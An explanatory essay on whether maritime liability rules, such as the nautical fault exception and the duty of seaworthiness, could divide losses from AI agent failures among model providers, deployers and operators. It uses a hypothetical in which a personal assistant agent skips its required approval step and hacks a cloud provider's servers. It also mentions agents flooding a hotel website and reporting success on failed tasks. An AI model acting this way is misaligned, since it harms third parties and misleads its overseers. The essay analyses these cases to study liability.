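# Dividing liability for AI agent failures among model providers, deployers and operators on the pattern of maritime law

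## The parties on a ship and behind an AI agent

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that acts through software tools. It can book a flight, change a database or move money, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. When an agent causes a loss, several companies have usually contributed. One trained the model, another built the agent and gave it access to tools, and a third may have been running it at the time. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), no jurisdiction has yet deliberately decided how these companies should share such losses.

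Merchant shipping has involved a similar mix of parties for centuries. A ship may belong to one company, follow the commercial orders of a second and carry goods belonging to a dozen more. Courts divide losses among them partly by what went wrong: a mistake in sailing the ship, a failure to make it fit for the voyage, or a business decision about where to send it. Whether liability for AI agents could be divided this way depends first on who the parties are and what it means for one of them to "pay".

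### One voyage, two contracts

On 8 December 1995 the *Starsin* left the Far East for Western Europe with timber and plywood from three Malaysian ports. Negligent stowage before departure caused the wood to deteriorate badly on the way. These facts come from the ruling of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, in *Owners of cargo lately laden on board the ship or vessel "Starsin"* (2003).

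The *shipowner* had let the vessel to Continental Pacific Shipping (CPS) on a time charter, under which a *charterer* hires a ship with its crew for a period and directs its commercial use. CPS ran a regular cargo service between the Far East and Europe. The *master*, or captain, commands the ship. The master and crew are normally the shipowner's employees, so a time charterer can choose the ports without employing them. The *cargo owners* in this case were four firms. The *carrier* is whichever company has contracted with the cargo owners to carry their goods, and it may be the shipowner or the charterer. *Strangers*, such as the owner of another ship in a collision or people whose beach an oil spill has fouled, have no contract with any of these companies.

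The *Starsin*'s voyage involved two kinds of contract. The *charterparty*, here between the shipowner and CPS, is the contract for the hire of the ship. A *bill of lading* concerns the goods. The carrier or its agent issues one for each parcel of cargo as a receipt and as evidence of the contract of carriage and of title, so a seller can pass it to a buyer while the goods are still at sea. The ship carried 17 parcels under 17 bills. The British government's *Background material* on shipping contracts explains that both kinds of contract exist on one voyage when a charterer fills the ship with other people's cargo. Their terms can conflict, and a shipowner may owe more to the holder of a bill than it promised its charterer.

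By the time the case reached the House of Lords, CPS was insolvent, so the cargo owners needed the shipowner to be the carrier. The front and back of the bills conflicted. On the front, a port agent had signed "As Agent for Continental Pacific Shipping (The Carrier)". On the back, two of the 35 conditions in tiny print made the shipowner the only contracting party. The trial judge held that CPS was the carrier, and the Court of Appeal disagreed by two to one. The House of Lords sided with the trial judge. Lord Bingham doubted that anyone holding a bill would expect to read through the small print to find out whom he was contracting with.

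The shipowner was therefore not liable in contract, but it could still face a claim in tort, the law of civil wrongs that need no contract. Against that claim it relied on a "Himalaya clause", which extends a carrier's protections to others who help perform the carriage. The majority held that the exemption in this clause conflicted with the Hague-Visby Rules, the international rules on carriage under bills of lading, according to the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments. *The Starsin*, in Lloyd's Shipping & Trade Law, opens with a remark by one of the judges, Lord Millett. He agreed with the trial judge that newcomers to maritime law would find it quite extraordinary how many cases were about nothing more than which company the cargo owner had contracted with. Shipping companies still litigate who the parties are after centuries of using standard forms, so AI companies will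 probably have the same trouble.

### One deployment

Suppose a travel company wants software that rebooks its customers when an airline cancels a flight. A *model provider* has trained a model and sells access to it. The travel company is the *deployer*. It builds the model into an agent, connects the agent to its booking system and payment account, and decides which actions need a person's approval. The *operator* is the team that runs the agent day to day, setting tasks, approving bookings and watching results. (Some AI companies use "operator" for the deployer.) The *customers* have contracts with the travel company. A small hotel whose website the agent floods with requests is a *stranger*, because it has no contract with the provider, deployer or operator.

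Real arrangements have more parties. For IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority convened over 20 lawyers, academics and company representatives, whose working list has nine kinds of actor. Among them are the makers of the tools an agent calls and firms that run agents on behalf of clients, so the operator need not belong to the deployer. The group also set down what each actor controls. Folded into the four roles that matter most here, its list looks like this:

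| Party | Within its control | Outside its control | Errors it could make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Training data and method, safety tests, built-in limits on output | How others prompt, adapt and use the model | Wrong or biased training data, weak filters |
| Deployer | Tools, permissions, added safeguards, points for human approval | Outages of outside tools, the model's basic tendencies | Wrong use for the agent, no regular testing |
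| Operator | Tasks and instructions, approvals, monitoring | Flaws in the system's design | Accepting results without a required check |
| Stranger | Almost nothing | Every decision in the AI supply chain | Supplying wrong information to the agent's user |

One organisation can hold several of these roles. A model provider that sells its own assistant to the public is also the deployer, and a firm that builds an agent for its own staff is both deployer and operator. Roles overlap in shipping too. MacLeod (2026) argues in *Vessel Charters in Sea and Space* that responsibility for a ship depends on the rights and duties that a charter allocates, whatever its title, and points to sham charters that exploit the gap between name and substance.

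A customer is roughly comparable to a cargo owner, and a hotel whose website an agent floods with requests to the owner of the other ship in a collision. The shipowner has no fixed counterpart, because the model provider keeps possession of the model in some deployments and hands it over in others.

### How a loss reaches a party

IMDA's group tested the law on a hypothetical accident. Alice uses a personal assistant agent sold by Company Y and has told it to ask her before taking any sensitive step. She tells it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. Her details are in a document hosted by cloud company Z, whose service is down for maintenance. The agent works out that Alice is asleep and that the class may fill up, so it hacks into Z's servers. Z loses money, and other people's data leaks, which leads to identity theft.

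*Contract* is the most direct route to compensation, but it generally binds only the parties to the agreement. Under Y's terms, Alice remains responsible for whatever the agent does. The people whose data leaked never agreed to those terms and cannot sue on them.

A victim can sue in *negligence* without having a contract with the defendant. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and caused a loss that was not too remote. Each step is difficult here. Y's relationship with Z and the other victims may be too distant to create a duty, since recognising one would come close to imposing a duty to the whole world. On breach, the group started from what each party controlled. The model provider could train the model to follow instructions, Y could test for unsafe behaviour, and Alice could write careful prompts, as she did. On remoteness, only the type of harm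 must be foreseeable, not the way it comes about, so the agent's strange behaviour is a weaker defence than it looks, though some harms may be of a type nobody foresaw. Everyone in the chain may also have taken reasonable care, in which case the victims cannot recover their losses in negligence.

*Product liability* does not depend on careless conduct in that way. Gabison and Xian (2025) explain in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that, under US law, a product may be defective in its design, manufacture or warnings, and an injured person can claim against anyone in the supply chain. Liability is usually strict, so a maker can be liable despite having taken care, although courts often judge designs by a test close to negligence. Whether an agent counts as a product is uncertain. Gabison and Xian think that agents become more like services as they become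 more autonomous, and liability for harm from services usually depends on negligence.

The remaining route is *liability for an employee or agent*. An employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. This is the usual route at sea. Veal writes in *Autonomous technology in shipping* that outsiders' claims fall mainly on the shipowner, either for its own default or for that of the people it is responsible for, chiefly the crew. A principal can also be at fault itself if it chooses or supervises an agent carelessly.

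An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot be an employee, and how far an employer's liability for employees can extend to it is an open question. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, summarise a proposal by the legal scholars Daniel Gervais and John Nay to treat the agent's conduct as that of the people and companies behind it, so that the AI is "the means of attribution, not its target." In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt warns that liability for another's wrongs ordinarily depends on how much control the principal has, so a company could reduce its exposure by controlling its agent less. He would instead consider each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to repair it. This is a serious objection to any scheme based on control, and it suggests asking what a party could have controlled as well as what it did control.

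### Who pays the victim and who bears the loss

Each of these routes determines whom the victim can collect from, but not who finally bears the loss. An oil spill in the Delaware River shows how much the two can differ.

In November 2004 the tanker *Athos I* was approaching a refinery berth when it struck an abandoned anchor that no one involved knew about. About 265,000 gallons of oil escaped, and the clean-up cost $133 million. The shipowner, Frescati, was liable under US pollution law regardless of fault, but the law capped its share at about $45 million, and a federal fund paid most of the rest. Both then sought to recover their money from CARCO, the company that had directed the ship to the berth. CARCO had hired the ship for that voyage from Star Tankers, which had it on time charter from Frescati. CARCO's contract with Star Tankers promised a safe berth. SCOTUSblog's *Court finds particular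 maritime safe berth clause constitutes charterer's warranty of safety* reports that the US Supreme Court held in 2020, by seven votes to two, that this promise was a guarantee, not just a promise to take care. The loss therefore fell on CARCO, although it had not paid for the clean-up and had not been careless.

A party can pass on a loss mainly through indemnity or contribution. An *indemnity* is a duty, usually set by contract, to reimburse another party for a loss it has had to pay. *Contribution* is a claim between parties liable to the same victim, so that each bears a fair share. It matters most under *joint and several liability*, where the victim may collect the whole sum from any one of them. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of how mock jurors divide fault when an AI system is involved, cites a Pennsylvania case in which the jury put 19% of the fault on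 an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two figures, which brought the employer to 64%, above the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability, so the victim could collect the full sum from the employer. An AI system cannot pay, so someone else must bear any share of fault that jurors assign to it, possibly the victim, who would then receive less compensation.

How a loss passes along a chain of contracts depends on the terms of each contract and on whether each party can pay. *Charterparty 'chain reaction'* (2020), a commentary by the marine insurer Gard, points out that Frescati's own contract with Star Tankers required only reasonable diligence in choosing berths. The US courts let Frescati bypass that contract and rely on CARCO's stronger promise. In English practice, each company sues only its own counterparty, which then sues the next one down. Under that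 approach Frescati would have had only the weaker promise, and since no one knew about the anchor, it might well have had to bear its part of the loss. Even a perfect claim against CPS would have done little for the owners of the *Starsin*'s timber, because CPS was insolvent.

The same separation could apply to AI contracts. IMDA's group considered a rule under which one company, chosen for its finances or its closeness to the victim, would compensate the victim first and then recover from the others according to how much control each had. The group expected recovery to be slow because of the technical evidence involved. Contracts could set each company's share in advance, but bargaining power would influence the terms, and the group feared that every company in the chain would disclaim responsibility until the end user bore the risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds the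 economic objection that a party that bears no loss has too little reason to prevent one.

### Dividing by operation

The *Athos I* loss followed an order to go to a particular berth, while the *Starsin* loss began with the stowing of cargo before departure. These cases raise the question of whether the final loss from an AI agent's failure could be divided by kind of operation instead of by company. *Preparing* would cover training and testing the model and giving the agent tools and permissions. *Steering* would cover the choices made at each step while the agent works. *Ordering* would cover the goals and limits that people give it. A company with several roles would then answer for each operation separately, and a change of corporate structure would not by itself shift the loss.

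Some writing on AI supports this idea. Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web software project Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that each party should answer for the decisions it controls, and IMDA's group would consider control, access to information and closeness to the user. But it is harder to identify who steers an AI agent than who steers a ship, which has a master with an employer. When Alice's agent decided to hack Z, its choice may have come from the model's training, Y's design and Alice's instructions all at once, and the agent's written reasoning is not a reliable record of the cause. Carey (2023), in *Contractual and Tortious Maritime Liability Regimes and the Introduction of Autonomous Vessels*, sees the same problem with autonomous vessels, since both fault-based rules (collision, carriage of goods) and strict ones (passengers, pollution) presuppose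 human choices.

Published work already covers parts of this comparison. Carey examines who should be liable when ships sail themselves, and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) traces liability for an autonomous vessel's accident from its manufacturer to other companies. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) proposes insurance pools for AI agents, modelled on shipowners' mutual insurance clubs. No published work appears to go through the rules that divide losses between shipowners, charterers and cargo owners and apply each one to model providers, deployers and operators.

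## Errors in navigation and management: what carriers are excused from

Shipping law treats mistakes in steering more leniently than mistakes in preparing a ship. Under the *navigational fault exception*, also called nautical fault, a carrier whose crew carelessly runs the ship onto rocks usually owes the owners of the ruined cargo nothing. This departs from the ordinary rule that an employer is liable for its employees' negligence. The exception matters because most sea cargo travels under the Hague Rules of 1924 or their amended version, the Hague-Visby Rules. *Nautical Fault* (Rochester, 2008) cites estimates that the two sets of rules cover 75 to 85% of world trade.

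### From contract clause to treaty

For most of its history, the law of carriage did not excuse carriers for their own negligence. English and American courts treated a carrier almost as an insurer of the goods, liable for any loss outside a few causes such as an act of God or an enemy attack. Shipowners tried to limit this liability by contract. A bill of lading of 1713 excluded only "the Danger of the Seas", and cargo owners resisted wider exclusions for the rest of the century. Steam, steel and growing trade then strengthened the shipowners' bargaining position, and by the late nineteenth century their bills excluded liability for almost everything, including the negligence of their own crews.

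English courts enforced these clauses on the ground of freedom of contract, but the US Supreme Court would not. In 1889, in a case over cargo lost when the British ship *Montana* ran aground off Wales on its way from New York, it held that a clause excluding liability for the crew's negligence was void as against public policy. British carriers responded with clauses sending disputes to London under English law (Sweeney, 1993, *Happy Birthday, Harter*). American exporters had few alternatives, since by 1890 foreign ships, chiefly British, carried 87% of US foreign trade by value.

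Congressman Michael Harter of Ohio introduced a bill against the negligence clauses, and the House of Representatives passed it in December 1892. At the Senate hearings a month later, the committee chairman gave the two sides time to negotiate, and they reached a compromise, though the negotiations left no official record. Under the resulting Harter Act of 1893, carriers could no longer contract out of liability for negligence in the "proper loading, stowage, custody, care, or proper delivery" of cargo. In exchange, an owner that had used due diligence to make its ship seaworthy and properly manned was not liable for "faults or errors in navigation or in the management of said vessel".

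The House's version excused errors of judgment only if the crew had navigated "with ordinary skill and care". The Senate removed those words, so the exception covers negligence as well as a careful captain's honest misjudgment.

Australia, New Zealand and Canada passed similar statutes, and the bargain then went into the Hague Rules. Article III requires the carrier to use due diligence, up to the moment of sailing, to make the ship seaworthy, and to look after the cargo properly and carefully. Article IV rule 2(a) frees the carrier from responsibility for loss resulting from the "act, neglect, or default" of the master, crew or pilot "in the navigation or in the management of the ship". *Carriage of Goods and Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Carey, 2026) quotes Sir Norman Hill, who represented the British shipowners in the negotiations. He told the drafting committee that his side had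 accepted the cargo interests' wording for Article III and now wanted its own wording for Article IV, because "our big point is the navigation point".

The shipowners had reasons as well as bargaining power. Congressman John Lind, who presented the final Harter text to the House, described a storm in which every man is worn out and one of them "falls asleep on the watch". He thought it wrong to hold an owner responsible for that after it had taken every precaution in equipping and manning the ship. Rochester collects the reasons lawyers have added since. The owner lost touch with its ship once it left port. A court would struggle to decide afterwards what a master should have done. The crew's lives and the owner's ship were at stake, so neither needed the threat of cargo claims to be careful. And a wreck usually cost the owner more than anyone else, so having to pay for the cargo too might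 ruin it.

Insurance is a further reason. The Supreme Court of New Zealand observed in *Tasman Orient Line CV v New Zealand China Clays Limited and Others* (2010) that a fixed division of risk gives both sides a clear basis for arranging insurance and lets insurers set premiums. Cargo insurance was already involved in 1889, when the cargo's insurer brought the *Montana* claim.

The argument that shipowners will be careful because their own ships are at risk has a gap, which Rochester also reports. A carrier decides how careful to be by weighing the cost of each precaution against the loss it would bear itself. If it bears only the loss of the ship, it will spend too little on precautions when the cargo is very valuable.

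### Managing the ship or caring for the cargo

Carriers are liable for careless treatment of cargo but not for careless management of the ship, so they have an incentive to describe a mistake as management. The courts needed a way to tell the two apart.

The steamship *Germanic* reached New York 36 hours late on 11 February 1899 with at least 213 tons of ice on it, and heavy snow then added to the weight. So that it could leave on schedule, the owners' shore staff unloaded from all five hatches at once while barges on both sides supplied coal. This left the ship top-heavy. On Monday evening, with most of the cargo ashore, it rolled far enough to put an open coal port underwater, and it sank beside its pier with the remaining cargo.

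In *The Germanic* (1905), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes held for the U.S. Supreme Court that when an act is both management of the ship and handling of cargo, its classification depends on "the primary nature and object of the acts which cause the loss". The owners had argued that any dealing with ship or cargo that affects the ship's fitness to carry goods is management of the ship. They were liable because the shore staff had been trying to get cargo ashore, even though the unloading was negligent only because of its effect on the ship's balance.

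Holmes contrasted this with an English case, *The Glenochil* (1896), in which a ship was also unloading in port when an engineer let water into a ballast tank and the water reached the cargo. The carrier escaped liability because the engineer was trying to steady the ship.

The House of Lords followed *The Glenochil* in *The Canadian Highlander* (1928). Hatch covers were negligently left off while the ship was under repair, and rain damaged a cargo of tinplate. The report in Lloyd's Law Reports, *Gosse, Millerd, Ltd. v. Canadian Government Merchant Marine, Ltd* (1928), distinguishes carelessness towards the cargo itself from "want of care of vessel indirectly affecting the cargo". The cargo owners won. A hatch cover is part of the ship, but people close it against the rain to protect the cargo. According to the CML CMI Database, the Lords inferred that the drafters left management of the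 ship undefined because they wanted to keep the meaning courts had already given it.

American courts ask what the operation was for, and English courts ask what the careless person failed to look after. The two tests usually lead to the same answer, but they could differ on facts like those of the *Germanic*. The unloading there endangered the ship first and harmed the cargo only through the ship, so a lawyer could plausibly call the carelessness a failure to care for the vessel.

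Liang and Li (2006), in *Abolishing the Exemption of Liability for Fault in Ship Management*, report the complaint that cargo owners find it very hard to prove whether a fault is one the carrier is excused for. They would keep the exception for faults in navigation and abolish it for faults in management, which would remove much of the dispute.

### Which claims the exception defeats

The exception is a defence only against the owners of the cargo on board, so the owner of another ship in a collision can still claim for negligent navigation.

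The exception for errors in navigation and management does not settle liability between shipowner and charterer. Carey points out that none of the international cargo conventions applies to charterparties unless the parties write it in, though many standard forms do so. Suppose a time charterer is the carrier, and cargo owners sue it in a country that does not recognise the exception. The charterer pays them, then claims against the shipowner, whose crew made the mistake. Under the Inter-Club Agreement, a standard formula for sharing cargo claims, the shipowner bears 100% of a claim caused by an error in navigation or management. So the shipowner usually has to reimburse its charterer for an error that the exception would excuse in a cargo owner's claim against the carrier. By the same logic, a rule protecting a deployer from its customers' claims would leave open what the deployer could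 recover from the model provider.

### A master who lied

In the early hours of 3 May 2001, the *Tasman Pioneer* was behind schedule on its way from Yokohama to Busan. Its master, Captain Hernandez, tried to save 30 to 40 minutes by taking a narrow channel between an island and the Japanese mainland in the dark, during a gale. The radar images vanished, and the ship hit rocks at about 15 knots.

The master did not call the coastguard. He steamed on for about two and a half hours towards the route he should have taken, while sea water flooded the holds. He told the crew to say that the ship had struck a floating object, and had the second mate draw a false course on the chart. Salvage tugs were on standby nearby, and the trial judge found that a prompt report would probably have saved the cargo on deck. The owners of that cargo put their loss at more than NZ$20 million.

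The cargo owners sued Tasman Orient Line, the charterer that had contracted to carry the goods. Both sides accepted that the exception covered the reckless shortcut, so the dispute was about whether it also excused the cover-up. The trial judge read a requirement of good faith into the exception and found for the cargo owners. The Court of Appeal of New Zealand reached the same result by two to one in *Tasman Orient Line CV v New Zealand China Clays Limited and Ors* (2009), reasoning that behaviour so selfish and outrageous was not navigation or management.

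In 2010 the Supreme Court of New Zealand reversed that decision and found for the carrier. The court held that the words "act, neglect or default" cover anything the master or crew do in navigating or managing the ship, however culpable, short of *barratry*. It defined barratry as causing damage intentionally, or "recklessly and with knowledge that damage would probably result". The cargo owners had not alleged barratry. They had pleaded that the captain lied to avoid blame, which the carrier admitted. The outcome thus depended partly on how they framed their claim. Had they alleged barratry, a court might have found that the captain knew the cargo would probably be damaged when he steamed on for hours in a holed ship.

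The court also cited a 2006 German decision on the *Cita*, whose watchkeeper had switched off the watch alarm, fallen asleep and run the ship aground. The carrier was not liable, so the exemption still covered Lind's sleeping sailor after more than a century.

### Abolition and its critics

Two later conventions leave the exception out. Under the Hamburg Rules of 1978, a carrier is liable for loss of or damage to goods in its charge unless it proves that it and its employees and agents took all measures that could reasonably be required, though fire has a separate rule. The Rotterdam Rules of 2008 also extend the duty of seaworthiness to the whole voyage. Carey quotes the maritime lawyer Paul Myburgh, who in 2009 called the exception "an unprincipled anachronism on the verge of extinction", but it is still in force because neither convention has replaced the Hague regime.

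Critics mainly argue that shipowners are no longer out of touch with their ships. They have satellite communications, radar and better charts, and international standards for crew training. Rail and road carriers have no comparable excuse. According to Liang and Li, supporters reply that larger ships with smaller crews put seafarers under more stress, that human error remains a major cause of accidents, and that insurance has adapted to the present division of liability.

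*One last case for the nautical fault exception?*, in Lloyd's Shipping & Trade Law, defends the exception more carefully. Courts have steadily widened the duty of seaworthiness. In *The CMA CGM Libra* (2021), for example, the UK Supreme Court held that a defective voyage plan made a ship unseaworthy. The article contends that, in practice, the exception now covers only professional errors by competent seafarers whose carrier has done everything required of it. Abolishing the exception without also reforming seaworthiness would make carriers pay for losses they had taken every available step to prevent.

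This answers the charge that the exception rewards badly run shipping companies, but it does not explain why the cargo owner should bear the loss, since employers on land regularly pay for the mistakes of competent, well-trained staff. "Professional errors" also understates what the exception can cover. Both sides in the *Tasman Pioneer* case agreed that the carrier had supplied a competent master, and the exception still protected the carrier from the consequences of his deceit.

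### An equivalent rule for AI agents

The counterpart for AI would excuse a deployer from liability to its customers for an agent's error during a task, if the deployer had prepared the agent properly. Nobody appears to have proposed such a rule, so the comparison that follows is inferred from the shipping rule.

Suppose the travel company has tested its rebooking agent, limited the agent's spending and given it only the access it needs, but after a cancellation the agent books a passenger onto a flight on the wrong day. The shipping exception does not cover every error at sea, because the carrier remains liable for careless treatment of the cargo. The booking was meant to serve the passenger, so on Holmes's test the mistake resembles bad unloading more than bad navigation, and the company would have to pay. If the exception covered every error during a task, the passenger would bear the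 loss.

Some errors would still be excused. If the agent runs short of storage and clears its working files, destroying a passenger's saved visa documents, its purpose is to keep itself running, just as the engineer's was to look after the ship when he filled the ballast tank. Such cases are probably a small share of what goes wrong. A ship is separate from its cargo, and the crew spend much of the voyage attending to the ship, whereas an agent that handles bookings, payments or records works on the customer's affairs at almost every step. The exception would therefore excuse very little if the ship-or-cargo limit applied, but without that limit it would excuse nearly everything and leave customers roughly where cargo owners were before 1893.

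Some of the old reasons for the exception also apply to AI agents better than others. The first was that nobody ashore could control a master at sea. A deployer has far more control than any shipowner had in 1893, because it can log every action its agent takes, hold payments for approval and stop the agent. But it can stop a failing agent in time only if somebody notices the problem. Carey quotes Britain's marine accident investigators, who concluded after recent collisions that "humans do not make good monitors" and that bored watchkeepers find other things to do. Carey adds that one remote master may eventually be in charge of three or four ships. An operator who watches dozens of agents that seldom fail will probably miss some failures too.

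Even if an agent can flood a hotel's website with requests before anyone reacts, the deployer could have set a limit on requests beforehand. Lack of control during the task therefore does not justify the excuse, because it depends on how well the deployer prepared. Noam Kolt warns that companies may reduce their liability by controlling their agents less, and excusing them for what they could not control would encourage this.

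Insurance is a better reason to excuse errors for some customers than for others. Cargo owners are mostly traders who know what their goods are worth and can insure them before they sail. A business that uses an agent to process invoices could do something similar if insurers offered the cover. A traveller stranded by an agent's wrong booking is unlikely to have a policy against software errors. It would probably be simpler for the deployer to buy a single policy covering its consumers and spread the cost over every sale.

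The argument that self-preservation encourages care largely fails for AI agents. A careless crew may drown and a careless owner may lose its ship, but an AI agent's software is intact after a failed task and can be used for the next customer. A deployer risks its reputation only if customers find out about the failure, so without liability it has less reason to be careful than a shipowner has.

The risk of ruin is a stronger argument for excusing deployers, because the same flaw in an agent can affect thousands of customers on the same day, and a small deployer might not survive the claims. But a cap on total liability would address that risk while still allowing each customer some compensation. Shipping law also has such caps, in rules that let a shipowner limit its liability after an accident.

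Whether customers would lose from the exception also depends on the rights they have now. They would be worse off than under ordinary negligence law. But in the accident that IMDA's group imagined, Alice's contract with Company Y already made her responsible for whatever her agent did, much as the bills of lading of the 1880s left cargo owners with almost no claim. Customers with terms like hers might gain from a bargain like the Harter Act's, in which they would give up claims for some errors during a task in return for a duty of careful preparation that no contract could remove. The duty is the more valuable part to them, and a legislature could adopt it without the exception.

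The *Tasman Pioneer* suggests a further condition for excusing a deployer. Most of the deck cargo was lost because nobody ashore learned of the grounding for hours. An agent can fail at a task and report that it succeeded. The New Zealand test depends on what the master intended or knew, which is hard to apply to software, but a deployer can check its agent's reports, for example by comparing a reported booking with the airline's records. A deployer excused for the first mistake could reasonably be liable for any further loss that such a check would have prevented.

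## Fitness before departure and the limits of each party's responsibility

In exchange for the navigational fault exception, a carrier must prepare its ship carefully, and this duty has a long case law. Article III rule 1 of the Hague Rules requires the carrier to use *due diligence*, meaning reasonable care, to make the ship seaworthy before it sails, including its crew, equipment, supplies and holds. A ship is *seaworthy* when the ship and its crew, documents and systems are fit for the intended voyage and cargo.

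Before the Hague Rules, English courts treated the carrier as guaranteeing a fit ship, so it could be liable for an unfit one even if it had taken reasonable care. The Rules replaced this guarantee with a duty of care. A court therefore has to decide whether the ship was fit and, if not, whether the carrier took reasonable care to make it so.

### Testing whether a ship is fit

To decide whether a ship was fit, courts usually ask whether a prudent owner who knew of the defect would have insisted on repairing it before sending the ship to sea. The wording goes back to a treatise that T. G. Carver published in 1900. Because the test assumes that the owner knew of the defect, an owner's ignorance of it does not make the ship fit. Whether the owner could have discovered the defect matters only when the court considers due diligence.

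The cargo owner must prove that the ship was unseaworthy and that this caused the loss. The carrier must then prove due diligence. Gard calls this a very heavy burden in *The Court of Appeal re-affirms the law on exercise of due diligence*.

Lord Hamblen collected examples of unfit ships in *Alize 1954 and another v Allianz Elementar Versicherungs AG and others* (2021), the UK Supreme Court ruling on the container ship *CMA CGM Libra*. Outdated charts, an unskilled crew or a poor system for maintaining the engines can make a ship unseaworthy. In a 1915 case, a ship carrying lemons from Naples to Marseille was unseaworthy because it had earlier called at Mombasa, a plague port, and the Marseille authorities were bound to fumigate it, which would damage the lemons.

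Not every defect makes a ship unseaworthy. One ship left port overloaded and could not pass through the Panama Canal, but it was seaworthy because the mistake caused only delay and expense. An open porthole makes a ship unseaworthy if nobody can reach it during the voyage, but not if the owner can reasonably expect the crew to close it in time.

### Why poor preparation defeats the exception

A carrier cannot rely on the navigational fault exception if its lack of due diligence left the ship unfit and the unfitness caused the loss. The Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, settled this in 1959. A ship's crew had used an acetylene torch to thaw frozen pipes during loading and started a fire, and the ship eventually had to be scuttled. The Privy Council called the duty to make a ship seaworthy "an overriding obligation" because Article III expressly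 makes the duty to care for cargo, but not the duty to make the ship seaworthy, subject to the carrier's exceptions. Lord Hamblen observed that the carrier would probably have escaped liability if the crew had used the torch just as carelessly after departure.

The owners of the *CMA CGM Libra* tried to narrow this rule. On 18 May 2011 the ship was leaving Xiamen in China for Hong Kong. Its crew had recorded their *passage plan*, which sets out a ship's route and the dangers along it, on a form and on the chart that the officers would steer by. The ship also carried an official notice warning that many places in and around the port were shallower than the chart showed. The notice gave a depth of at least 14 metres at low tide for the *fairway*, the channel between the buoys. A careful sailor reading the notice would have concluded that only the fairway was safe, but the crew did not copy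 the warning onto the chart or the form. On the way out the master decided to leave the fairway and pass west of a buoy, and the ship struck a shoal that the chart did not mark.

Salvage cost about $9.5 million. The ship's owners claimed about $13 million in *general average*, a rule under which everyone with property at risk on a voyage shares the cost of saving it. Most of the cargo owners paid, but about 8% refused, so the lawsuit concerned about $800,000. A shipowner cannot collect general average for a danger that its own breach of contract caused, and those who refused argued that the missing warning had made the ship unseaworthy.

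The trial judge, Sir Nigel Teare, found that the master was negligent in leaving the fairway but would probably have stayed in it if the chart had shown the warning. He also found the master competent, and the cargo owners' expert did not criticise the shipowners' safety procedures or audits.

The owners argued that seaworthiness concerned the ship and its equipment, whereas planning a passage was navigation and so came under the exception. They also argued that they had taken reasonable care by hiring a competent crew, supplying the chart and the notice, and putting proper procedures in place. They said an owner should not have to second-guess its master's navigational decisions whenever a ship leaves port.

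The Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments. It accepted that planning a passage is navigation and that the crew's omission was a navigational fault, but held that the same fault can also make a ship unseaworthy, in which case the overriding duty applies. Lord Hamblen tested the owners' distinction between equipping a ship and using the equipment by imagining a ship that sails with no passage plan. Its owners would have supplied everything the crew needed to draw one up, yet the ship would clearly be unfit. He saw no difference if the crew's plan had a dangerous gap. The US Supreme Court had taken a similar view in 1901, in a case where a crew had not securely fastened the port covers before sailing. On due diligence, the UK court held the *Libra*'s owners liable for the crew's carelessness because they had entrusted the crew with preparing the ship.

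The owners also warned that such a ruling would move losses from cargo insurers to shipowners' insurers. Lord Hamblen replied that cargo owners would still have to prove that a serious defect in the plan had caused the loss, and that careless navigation during the voyage would often be the cause instead.

Paragraph 142 of the judgment sorts errors by stage and cause. *Planning* includes gathering information about the route, *execution* means following the plan, and *monitoring* means checking the ship's progress against it.

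| Stage of the error | What lay behind it | Does the exception protect the carrier? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, before departure, leaving the ship unseaworthy | Carelessness by the crew | No, even if the crew was competent and the carrier's systems were sound |
| Execution or monitoring, during the voyage | A mistake by a competent crew working under proper systems | Yes, in principle |
| Execution or monitoring, during the voyage | The carrier's failure to have proper systems | No |
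| Execution or monitoring, during the voyage | The carrier's lack of care over the crew's competence | No |

The Admiralty Court decided a more recent case, *Unity Ship Group S.A. v Euroins Insurance JSC* (2026), on the master's competence. On the evening of 20 March 2023 the *Happy Aras*, carrying soya beans from Ukraine to Turkey, ran aground on a Turkish peninsula without slowing down. The master had sent the lookout to make tea, missed a turn and effectively ignored the alarm that checks whether anyone on the bridge is alert. Afterwards he made false entries in the ship's logs, or had others make them. The court accepted that one mistake, or even several, does not necessarily make a sailor incompetent, but it described this master's conduct as "a complete dereliction of duty" and held that he had made the ship unseaworthy.

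The owner then had to prove due diligence. Its manager said that the master had worked for him for three years, held the right certificates, and had good evaluations and a positive reference, but only the certificates were in evidence. The Centre for Maritime Law's *Unity Ship Group SA v Euroins Insurance JSC (The Happy Aras)* (2026) points out that an owner should also interview a sailor and question previous employers. The owner lost its claim for about $1.27 million. The passage plan was also poor, but this did not count against the owner, because the ship would not have grounded if the master had followed it.

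### The orbit of responsibility

The *Libra*'s crew were the owners' employees. A carrier may also be liable for the carelessness of outside specialists, depending on its *orbit of responsibility*, which is the period and the work it must answer for, including work it entrusts to others.

In 1953 the *Muncaster Castle* carried ox tongues from Sydney to London, and 113 cases arrived damaged by seawater. Earlier that year a reputable repair firm had opened some valve covers for an inspection, and its fitter had not tightened the nuts properly when he closed them. The fault was not visible, and the owners' superintendent had not been careless.

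The owners won at trial and in the Court of Appeal. The CML CMI Database summarises the appeal judges' reasons, which make a good case for letting a carrier rely on experts. They reasoned that a carrier is not a ship repairer, so it performs its duty by hiring a skilled firm and having a competent person supervise the work. They also feared that the opposite rule would make an owner liable for hidden bad work done at any time in the ship's history, which would nearly restore the old guarantee.

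The House of Lords reversed the decision in 1961. Lord Radcliffe reasoned that the carrier's duty covers the work of making the ship seaworthy, so the carrier is liable for carelessness in that work, whether by an employee, a contractor or a subcontractor. Carey quotes another judge, Lord Hobson, who accepted that ships had become more complicated but did not think this was a reason to interpret the law more leniently for shipowners.

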